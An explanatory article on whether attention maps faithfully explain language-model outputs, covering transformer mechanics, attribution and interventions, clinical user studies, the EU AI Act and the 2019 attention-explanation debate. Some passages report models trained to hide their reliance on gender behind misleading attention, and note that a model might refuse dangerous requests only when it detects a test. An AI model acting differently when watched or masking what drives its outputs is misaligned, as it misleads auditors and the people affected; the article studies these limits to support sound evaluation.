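# Explaining language models with attention maps, and the further evidence such explanations need

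## Basics of attention maps, attribution scores and probes

An attention map shows the weights that a language model gave to the words of a text while processing it. Most maps display the text with some words shaded, and the darkest words have the most weight. The weights come from the transformer, the design used in most of today's language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and remarked that attention might also make models easier to interpret.

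The shading in an attention map shows only how some components of the model distributed their weight, though people often read it as the model's reason for its answer. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort incoming notes, and the model labels "Patient denies chest pain" as not urgent. If "denies" has the darkest shade, the negation may explain the label, but the model could also have reached it in another way. Understanding why requires knowing where the weights come from and what else happens between the text and the answer.

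### From text to output

A language model splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, which anyone can download and inspect, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers.

From there on, the model keeps one running vector at each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's own vector, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. At any depth, the running vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

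A layer has two parts, attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between positions by building a new vector at one position from a weighted sum of vectors at other positions. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. In the hospital example, the vector at "pain" initially holds nothing about the word "denies", and only an attention head can add that information.

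After the last layer, the model turns the running vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the running vector is a sum, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write an output token's score as the sum of direct contributions from every head, every feed-forward network and the original token vector.

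An attention map covers only the attention heads. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the attention layers hold 0.96 billion parameters and the feed-forward networks hold 114.7 billion, although the model uses only about 5.1 billion parameters in total for each token. These counts give some idea of how much computation a map leaves out, but they don't measure how much each part influences an answer.

### What one attention head computes

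A head multiplies the running vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that the head is updating. The head compares this query with the key at each available position, and the better the match, the more weight that position gets. The value vector is the content that the head takes from a position, and the attention weight multiplies it. Vaswani and colleagues put the whole operation in one line:

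Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the dimension of a key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dot products tend to grow with d, and very large scores make training difficult, so the formula divides by √d. In gpt-oss, d is 64, so the divisor is 8.

Softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

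- The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and their total is 11.11.
- Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted sum is (0.76, 0.33). The head passes this sum through one more learned matrix and adds the result to the running vector.

The weights from this calculation are relative. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of 0.67 shows only that a token scored higher than the others, and it may still match the query poorly. The weights in an ordinary head must also sum to 1 even if no token in the text is relevant, and much of that weight often goes to an attention sink, a position (often the first token) that receives very high attention but carries little meaning.

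Some newer models relax this rule. OpenAI added a learned term to the denominator of the softmax in gpt-oss, which lets a head give no weight to any token. If that term equalled 7.39 in the example above, the weights would shrink to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 would go to no token. Software that rescales the weights to sum to 1 would hide this unassigned weight. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention sinks still appear at the first token in gpt-oss-20b despite the extra term, particularly in the middle layers.

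The other feature, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is that a head selects which positions to draw on separately from what to copy from them. Queries and keys determine the weights, while the value vectors and the final matrix determine what the head writes. An attention map shows the weights but not the content the head copies.

### How a map is made, and the choices inside it

For a text of *n* tokens, one attention head produces an *n* × *n* grid of weights, with a row for each query position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the simplest kind of map as a heatmap of this grid, drawn for each head and layer. When a map is shown as a sentence with shaded words, the shading usually represents a single row of the grid. In models that generate text from left to right, half of the grid is empty because the model blocks each position from drawing on later ones. The first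 token therefore gives all its weight to itself.

Each input produces many attention maps, one for every head in every layer. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a tool in which the user selects a layer, one or more heads and, optionally, a token. Vig counted 384 attention patterns per input for BERT-Large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. gpt-oss-120b, with 36 layers of 64 heads, has 2,304.

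Attention patterns differ sharply between heads. In GPT-2, Vig found a head in which each word gives its weight to the word before it, and another that spreads its weight almost evenly over the preceding words. In a third, "She" put strong weight on "nurse", and "He" put more on "doctor". Someone looking for a convincing picture will therefore probably find one, so selecting heads by a rule fixed in advance is safer. *WISH* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, ranks heads by how much the score of a given output word would change if the head could no longer draw on the image. In one example it keeps 71 of the model's 1,024 heads.

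Many maps avoid the selection by averaging. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) lists averaging over heads, layers or both as standard practice. Averaging can hide differences between heads. If one head gives 0.9 of its weight to "denies" and 0.1 to "pain", and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each word, which describes neither head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also covers attention rollout, which multiplies the grids of successive layers together to approximate the flow of information from input to output. Before multiplying, rollout averages each grid with one in which every position keeps its own content. The equal weights are a convention and aren't measured in the model.

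A left-to-right model computes its next token from the last position, so the last row, which has that position as its query, is normally the relevant one for explaining that token. The row for "pain" instead shows what went into the vector at "pain". A three-token answer has three relevant rows, one for each token.

Even when the reader looks at the right row, the labels on a map can mislead. A map prints the original word at each position, but in deeper layers the vector at that position also contains information from other positions. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers a position's vector had moved substantially away from the vector of its original token. Attention to "pain" in a deep layer may therefore also be attention to information from "denies". They also shuffled the token vectors and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically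 structured. They give no figures for either result, so both are better treated as warnings than as measurements.

Finally, the design of the model limits what a map can show. In gpt-oss, every second layer can draw on only the most recent 128 tokens, so a blank area further back in those layers doesn't show that the earlier text was irrelevant. Maps cover even less of hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, the two families studied in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026). In Qwen3.5 only one layer in four uses the softmax attention described above, and in the Granite models only four layers in 40 do. The other layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state and yields no ordinary map.

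A reader cannot reproduce or judge an attention map reported without its layer, heads, averaging rule and query position.

### Three questions and the tools for each

An attention map directly shows only where a head put its weight, though readers also tend to consult it to learn which input tokens changed the output and what information the model holds about the text.

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that a model's attention map can change greatly while its answers stay the same. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. At the layer where the lookup first succeeded, 0.83 of the final position's attention went to the correct entry. The researchers then zeroed the output of the linear-attention layers just before that layer. Attention to the correct entry fell to 0.06, yet the model still got every answer right,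 because later layers recovered the information. Its preference for the right word over an alternative did shrink by about half.

In a further test, they took a prompt that asked about another word and copied the output of the same linear-attention layers, at the final position only, into the original prompt's run. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases, so these layers, which have no ordinary attention map, determined which entry it retrieved.

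Attribution scores are the usual tool for finding which tokens changed the output. Each score is a number that estimates how much an input token contributed to a given output, according to a particular method. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes one score per input position for a single prediction, with a plus or minus sign if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. If deleting "denies" cut the probability of "not urgent" from 0.8 to 0.3, a deletion-based method would give the word a score of 0.5. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that popular methods disagree with one another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

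To test what information a model holds, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read that information from the model's internal activations. For example, a probe might test whether the vector at "pain" indicates that the symptom is absent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as correlational. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

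An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to internal activations, made to see whether the output changes. Both experiments by Zeng and colleagues were interventions, and so is deleting a word to compute an attribution score. Ferrando and colleagues give an example of an internal intervention, in which a model's prediction flips from "Italy" to "France" when a single activation is replaced with the one from another input. Interventions can connect the other evidence to the output. For example, if a head gives heavy weight to "denies", or a probe finds negation at "pain", changing that head or activation tests whether it affected the output.

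### Faithful and plausible explanations

These tools all produce candidate explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways such an explanation can succeed. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies this distinction to the fluent written explanations that language models now produce, which can persuade people and still fail to reflect the computation behind the output.

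Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the judge believes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. An obviously bad one would at least make the judge suspicious.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes such a case with attention maps. The researchers trained classifiers, of an older design than the transformer, to predict from a short biography whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. They showed three people the biographies with words highlighted by attention, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. With ordinary attention, they said yes for 66% of predictions. The researchers also trained classifiers that kept attention off the gendered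 words while still relying on gender. Participants shown those maps thought gender had not influenced the predictions, and rated the explanations only slightly less trustworthy than the originals. Three participants are too few to say how often people would be fooled, but the maps were certainly unfaithful, because the researchers had designed them to be.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since anyone who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model's answers when content words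 were highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights showed nothing about how the model reached those answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the model, so a critic who searches long enough can find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment analysis of film reviews but not for question answering, and its success on the reviews would not justify using it on a hospital's notes.

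## Deciding what the explanation must support

Anyone preparing an explanation should begin by writing down the claim it makes and the decision that depends on it. For the hospital note, the claim might be "The model labelled this note 'not urgent' because of the word 'denies'", and the decision might be a nurse's choice to leave the patient in the waiting room. The claim should name the model version, the input or range of inputs, the output, and the output the model might have given instead. It also helps to note what the nurse would do differently if the claim were false. A rough explanation is enough if nothing would change, but the claim needs much stronger evidence if the nurse would have called a doctor.

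### Separating the evidence from its interpretation

Writing the claim down also shows that someone had to interpret the attention map to reach it. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) divide every explanation into evidence, which is objective information from the model such as an attention weight or a gradient, and interpretation, which is the meaning people give that evidence. For example, "The final position gave 0.6 of its weight to 'denies'" is evidence, while "'Denies' made the model choose 'not urgent'" is an interpretation that can be wrong even if the weight is correct.

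In their notation, a method ξ extracts evidence *e* from a model *M*, its input *x* and its prediction *ŷ*, and an interpretation *g* turns that evidence into an explanation *E*:

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)  and  E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

The weights have no meaning until someone supplies *g*, so judging faithfulness starts with *g*. Rizzo and colleagues want an interpretation to be testable, like a good experimental hypothesis, with clear independent and dependent variables. In the hospital example, these could be the presence of "denies" and the probability of "not urgent". "The model focused on the negation" is not enough, because it doesn't predict what would change if the negation were absent. Rizzo and colleagues also warn that people tend to explain behaviour through beliefs and intentions, which can produce plausible but unfaithful interpretations. The name "attention" probably encourages this tendency.

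The framework also rates how much of a model a piece of evidence could explain. For attention, Rizzo and colleagues divide the number of parameters in the attention layer by the number in the whole model. All the attention layers of gpt-oss-120b together would score below 1%, but parameter counts don't measure how much the layers influence an answer.

### A ladder of claims

People use attention maps to support claims of very different strength. The table lists four, from easiest to hardest to support.

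| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A head attended here | "This head gave 'denies' 0.6 of the final position's weight." | The recorded weights, with the layer, head, query position and any averaging |
| Attention correlates with errors | "Negations get more attention in notes that the model mislabels." | Many inputs with known correct answers, and controls for other differences between the two groups |
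| This phrase drove this output | "The model chose 'not urgent' because of 'denies'." | An intervention on the phrase in this input that changes the output more than the same intervention on random tokens |
| The model does not use a forbidden feature | "The patient's gender never affects the label." | Interventions on the feature, and on stand-ins for it, across the range of inputs that the model will meet |

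Showing that "denies" drove the label requires changing the word and observing the output. In the earlier example, deleting "denies" cut the probability of "not urgent" by 0.5. Suppose deleting one randomly chosen word cuts it by only 0.02 on average. Without this random baseline, nobody could tell whether deleting any word would lower the probability as much.

A claim that the model ignores a feature is the hardest to support, because a single counterexample refutes it. If a tester swaps the patient's gender in 300 randomly chosen notes and the label never changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a hospital that sorts 100,000 notes a year, that rate would change the labels of 1,000 notes. The tester also has to consider stand-ins for gender, such as first names or a mention of pregnancy. Light shading on the gendered words doesn't show that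 the model ignores gender, since the biography classifiers described earlier relied on gender while putting little attention on such words.

### What a correlation with errors can show

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested whether attention correlates with errors. They told ten openly available models "I believe that X", then asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models often answered no when X was false.

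For each question with a false X, Nguyen and Salim measured how much of the last prompt token's attention fell on X, averaged over all heads and layers. The mean share was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The share was 0.016 for correct answers and 0.022 for wrong ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.038 and 0.071 in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. A longer claim can receive more attention because it has more tokens, so they controlled for length, and the difference remained significant in the same nine models.

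Even so, this correlation doesn't explain any single wrong answer. Two groups with different averages can still have many overlapping members, so we can't tell from a share of 0.022 on one question whether the model will get it wrong, let alone why. Something else could cause both the attention and the error. A strikingly false claim, for example, might draw more attention and also be more likely to prompt a correction. The measurement also comes from the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning, and the final answer can depend on that reasoning.

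To test for a causal role, Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention to X while the model answered by subtracting a constant from the relevant scores before the softmax. Subtracting 2, for instance, shrinks a token's exponential to about 0.14 times its original size. In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the attention to X raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. When the question was instead whether X was true, accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't simply become more inclined to say yes.

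The other nine models showed no such benefit. Averaged over true and false claims, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B and changed by less than one point in the other eight. The correlation was significant in nine models, but the intervention clearly supported a causal role in only one. It doesn't rule out a causal role in the others, because three of the models were already about 95% accurate or better and had little room to improve, and the intervention didn't remove any information about X that had already reached other prompt positions.

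Changing the prompt gave a much clearer result. Across four ways of stating a belief, the models' average accuracy on false claims was 48.3%. Telling them that their job was not fact-checking raised it to 80.7%, while telling them to check the facts first lowered it to 37.2%. This is good evidence that fact-checking causes many of the errors, and it required no attention maps.

### Where a wrong explanation can cause harm

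Attention is a common way to explain models that process clinical text. *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers published from 2018 to 2022. Attention was the most common method, used in 11 papers, followed by feature importance in eight. One system assigned medical codes to records and displayed the weights of words and sentences as its interpretation. Thirty-seven of the papers explained individual predictions, and only five tried to explain a model's overall behaviour.

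Huang and colleagues class attention as inherently interpretable, which assumes the interpretation that Rizzo and colleagues say needs testing. They also call the lack of systematic evaluation a major problem in the field. Their count covers research up to 2022, much of it on older kinds of model, so it doesn't show how often hospitals use attention maps today.

In content moderation, a wrong explanation can make a bad removal look justified. If an attention map highlights an insult in a post, a moderator may uphold the post's removal even if the model was reacting to the writer's dialect. The moderator needs to know what drove the model's output for that post, while a platform deciding whether to retrain the model needs evidence from many posts.

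An explanation of a legal or benefits decision often has to support two claims. A person refused a benefit needs to know what caused the refusal, and the agency may have to show that nationality played no part in it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) warns that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences can prevent certain groups from accessing public services.

An auditor checking a language model for unsafe behaviour similarly needs to know whether a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test would also refuse outside the test. That may require showing that the refusals didn't depend on signs that the request was part of a test. An attention map with little weight on those signs can't show this, and an auditor who relied on it might approve an unsafe model.

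### What explanations do to their users

Experiments with clinicians give little support for the common expectation that an explanation will help users catch a model's mistakes. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor saw 16 cases, divided among four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation alone, and an AI recommendation with a simple explanation of which patient data mattered most.

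The AI's advice influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Compared with no advice, fluid doses shifted by 90 ml per hour with the recommendation alone and by 85 ml per hour when an explanation was added. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount in both conditions. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so a satisfaction survey would have been a poor test.

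In a later experiment, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care physicians treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. The physicians chose doses, saw a safe or deliberately unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then revise their choice. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704). Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference.

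Nagendran and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians. But the sample was too small to rule out a real difference, and looking at an explanation is only an indirect sign of using it. Every physician saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without any. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), another simulation study, likewise reports no difference in visual attention to the explanations. Its physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they didn't stop all the unsafe ones.

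Wysocki, Davies and colleagues found signs that explanations can make users too quick to agree, in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2022). They asked 23 healthcare professionals whether to admit or discharge ten fictional cancer patients with COVID-19. For the first five patients, participants saw a model's recommendation and risk score. For the other five, they also saw a plot of earlier patients and a bar chart of the features behind the score. When participants agreed with the model, their median decision time was 48 seconds without the explanation and 38 seconds with it. When they disagreed, the median was 61 seconds without it and 84 seconds with it, though that difference was not significant.

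Wysocki and colleagues interpret this pattern as a risk of confirmation bias, in which an explanation reassures people about a choice they had already made. They acknowledge that participants may also have sped up through practice or lost interest, because the explained cases always came last.

The model wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each set. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed that recommendation without the explanation, and 11 did so with it. We can't tell from this difference whether the explanation helped, because the two patients had different problems and there was only one such case per condition. About half of the participants said the explained version gave them more help when they were unsure, while 22% said it gave them less.

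These experiments used charts and scores, so their results may not carry over to shaded words in a note. One advantage of highlighted text is that users can immediately read the words in context. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, argues that trust ratings and final decisions can't show whether users went back to the original evidence. A hospital testing attention maps could therefore record whether nurses reread the note, and include some notes that the model has labelled wrongly. Nurses may discover a wrong label by rereading the note, but they can't find out this way whether the model relied on the shaded words.

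### What the law asks for

Two articles of the EU AI Act set requirements that an explanation may have to meet. One of these, Article 86, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. According to *Article 86* on the RGPD site, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

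Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the Act's term for the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The systems must also come with clear and correct instructions (*Article 13*, RGPD site).

Only Article 86 applies as of December 2026. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't cover.

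Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is uncertain how far a person could enforce the right to an explanation before December 2027. An organisation making such decisions now would be safer preparing explanations than assuming that the right cannot yet be enforced.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the research programme AlgoSoc, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's top court, interpreted this right to include the reasons for a particular result. The Advocate General wrote this opinion before the AI Act was adopted.

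Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 names an explanation method, so neither requires an attention map or treats one as sufficient. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For a refused benefit, the explanation would usually have to include what caused the refusal, and finding the cause requires an intervention as well as an attention map. Article 86 also covers the organisation's decision as a whole. If a caseworker read the model's output and then refused the application, the explanation has to include the caseworker's reasons, which no test of the model can reveal.

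## What experiments have found about attention as an explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The best-known experiments date from before 2025 and mostly used text classifiers that are small and simple by today's standards. People still cite their conclusions, including for transformers, which few of the early experiments tested.

Most of the classifiers had the same basic design. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, produces a vector at each position, and any word in the text can influence any of these vectors. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so researchers don't have to choose a head, a layer or an averaging rule. These classifiers therefore look like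 an easy case for explaining predictions with attention weights.

### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of which tokens matter, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

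The first test compared the ranking of each text's tokens by attention with their rankings by two kinds of attribution score. One score used gradients, and the other, leave-one-out, came from deleting each token in turn. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. A score of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

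Jain and Wallace found that a BiLSTM's attention weights agreed only modestly with two other measures of word importance, gradients and leave-one-out. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. But when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each token without its neighbours, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the BiLSTM had lowered the correlations, because it can mix information from the whole text into each word's vector.

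A low correlation could also come from noise, since the ranking of dozens of irrelevant words means little. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, those two measures agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention.

For its second test, "Attention is not Explanation" kept each text's vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. For many texts, the output barely changed even though one token had originally received a large weight. The paper then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. It measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts,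 the search found replacements close to that maximum.

In one negative film review, the original attention weights emphasised "waste" and the replacement weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. A reader shown the second map would get a very different idea of why the model classified the review as negative.

The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace thought this was because a few words in a discharge summary indicate diabetes very reliably, and the prediction changes sharply if those words lose their weight.

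The same tests gave similar results for other predictions from hospital notes. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) covers predictions of readmission, death within a year and common conditions for intensive-care patients, and of complications after hip or knee surgery. In the recurrent models, attention's correlation with gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, and most predictions stayed the same under very different attention weights.

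The researchers also tried weights from a simpler model, a logistic regression that scores each word separately. They compared the versions by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The recurrent model scored 0.83 with its own attention, 0.80 when they swapped in the simpler model's weights after training, and 0.82 when they trained it with those weights from the start. Without an attention layer, it scored 0.74. Attention improved the predictions, but quite different weights worked almost as well, so a clinician couldn't infer from one set of weights which words the prediction needed.

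### How many tokens must go before the decision flips

Replacement weights are artificial, and a model might never produce them. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this problem. They started with the trained model's attention weights, set some to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. This removes the corresponding vectors from the average. If attention ranks the vectors by importance, removing the highest-ranked ones should soon change the model's decision.

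The classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some applied attention to every word, and others had a final attention layer over whole sentences. The test was more lenient than the earlier one because it measured only whether attention identified the important vectors, and those vectors may already combine information from many words.

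Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But in the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith removed vectors one by one, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's decision changed. They compared this order with a random order, an order based on gradients, and an order based on the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. Removing vectors by attention weight often took fewer removals than the random order but more than using gradients. In all 16 models whose encoders mix information between words or sentences, removing vectors by gradient changed the decision first on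 at least 1.6 times as many texts as removing them by attention weight.

Changing the label also took a surprisingly high number of removals. For several combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their label until nearly every vector was removed. A map with five dark words would be misleading in such a case, because the model could give the same answer without any of them.

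Changing the encoder made a large difference here too. Models with a convolutional encoder, in which each word's vector draws on only the two words on either side, changed their decisions much sooner than the recurrent models that attended to words. Models with no encoder changed theirs sooner still, and their attention identified the important words about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that attention becomes a poor guide to the original words once the encoder has mixed them together.

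### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing and objected only to the replacement weights. In a normal classifier, the weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. They also gave no baseline for how much attention varies between ordinary training runs.

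Wiegreffe and Pinter argued as well that replacement weights are bound to exist when the output is a single number. Suppose the final layer gives the vector at position *t* a score sₜ. The prediction then depends only on the weighted total of these scores:

total = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

Here αₜ is the attention weight at position *t*. If three positions have scores of 3, 3 and −1, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted total of 2.6. Swapping the first two weights gives the same total, but the map then highlights a different word. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, which leaves room for many such swaps.

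They proposed four tests. The table shows F1 scores for three of them. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
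| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the BiLSTM's learned weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from a BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

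The first test forces the model to give every position the same weight. If the model performs just as well, its attention layer contributes little, and an attention map has little to explain. Equal weights lowered the diabetes model's score by 0.069 but made almost no difference on two news datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped. A developer can run this test on a small classifier with little compute before showing anyone a map.

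The second test is to train the same model several times from different random starting values and see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. Over eight runs, the weights were fairly stable on SST. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients is less remarkable than it first seemed.

The third test used the BiLSTM's attention weights to guide a network that sees each word in isolation. The network did better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's attention contains information about which words are useful for the task. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be useful to one model even if another model did not rely on it.

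**A trained adversary.** The last test answers the objection that no real model would produce the replacement weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model *a* to imitate the predictions of the original model *b* while attending to different positions. For each text, training minimised this quantity:

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures the difference between the two predictions, and the second measures the difference between the two sets of attention weights. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. On all four datasets, the resulting models made nearly the same predictions as the original, while their attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

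Jain and Wallace's central finding therefore held in a weaker form. Trained models can make the same predictions with substantially different attention, although the differences were smaller than in the text-by-text search. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the weights further from the originals, the simple network usually performed poorly with the new weights. On IMDb, for example, its score fell from 0.905 to 0.700. The anaemia task was an exception, partly because the adversary's weights there stayed closer to the originals.

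The adversary results may not extend beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and natural language inference. Another method might still succeed. Developers can also train a model so that its attention weights don't show a feature it uses, as Pruthi and colleagues did with the biography classifiers described earlier.

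### Whether an explanation must be unique

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace argued that the words "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the same negative prediction, so a map that highlights one of them is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation", and that finding a second one doesn't make the first false. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction might have several valid explanations, but thought a model should then highlight all of them. They conceded that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

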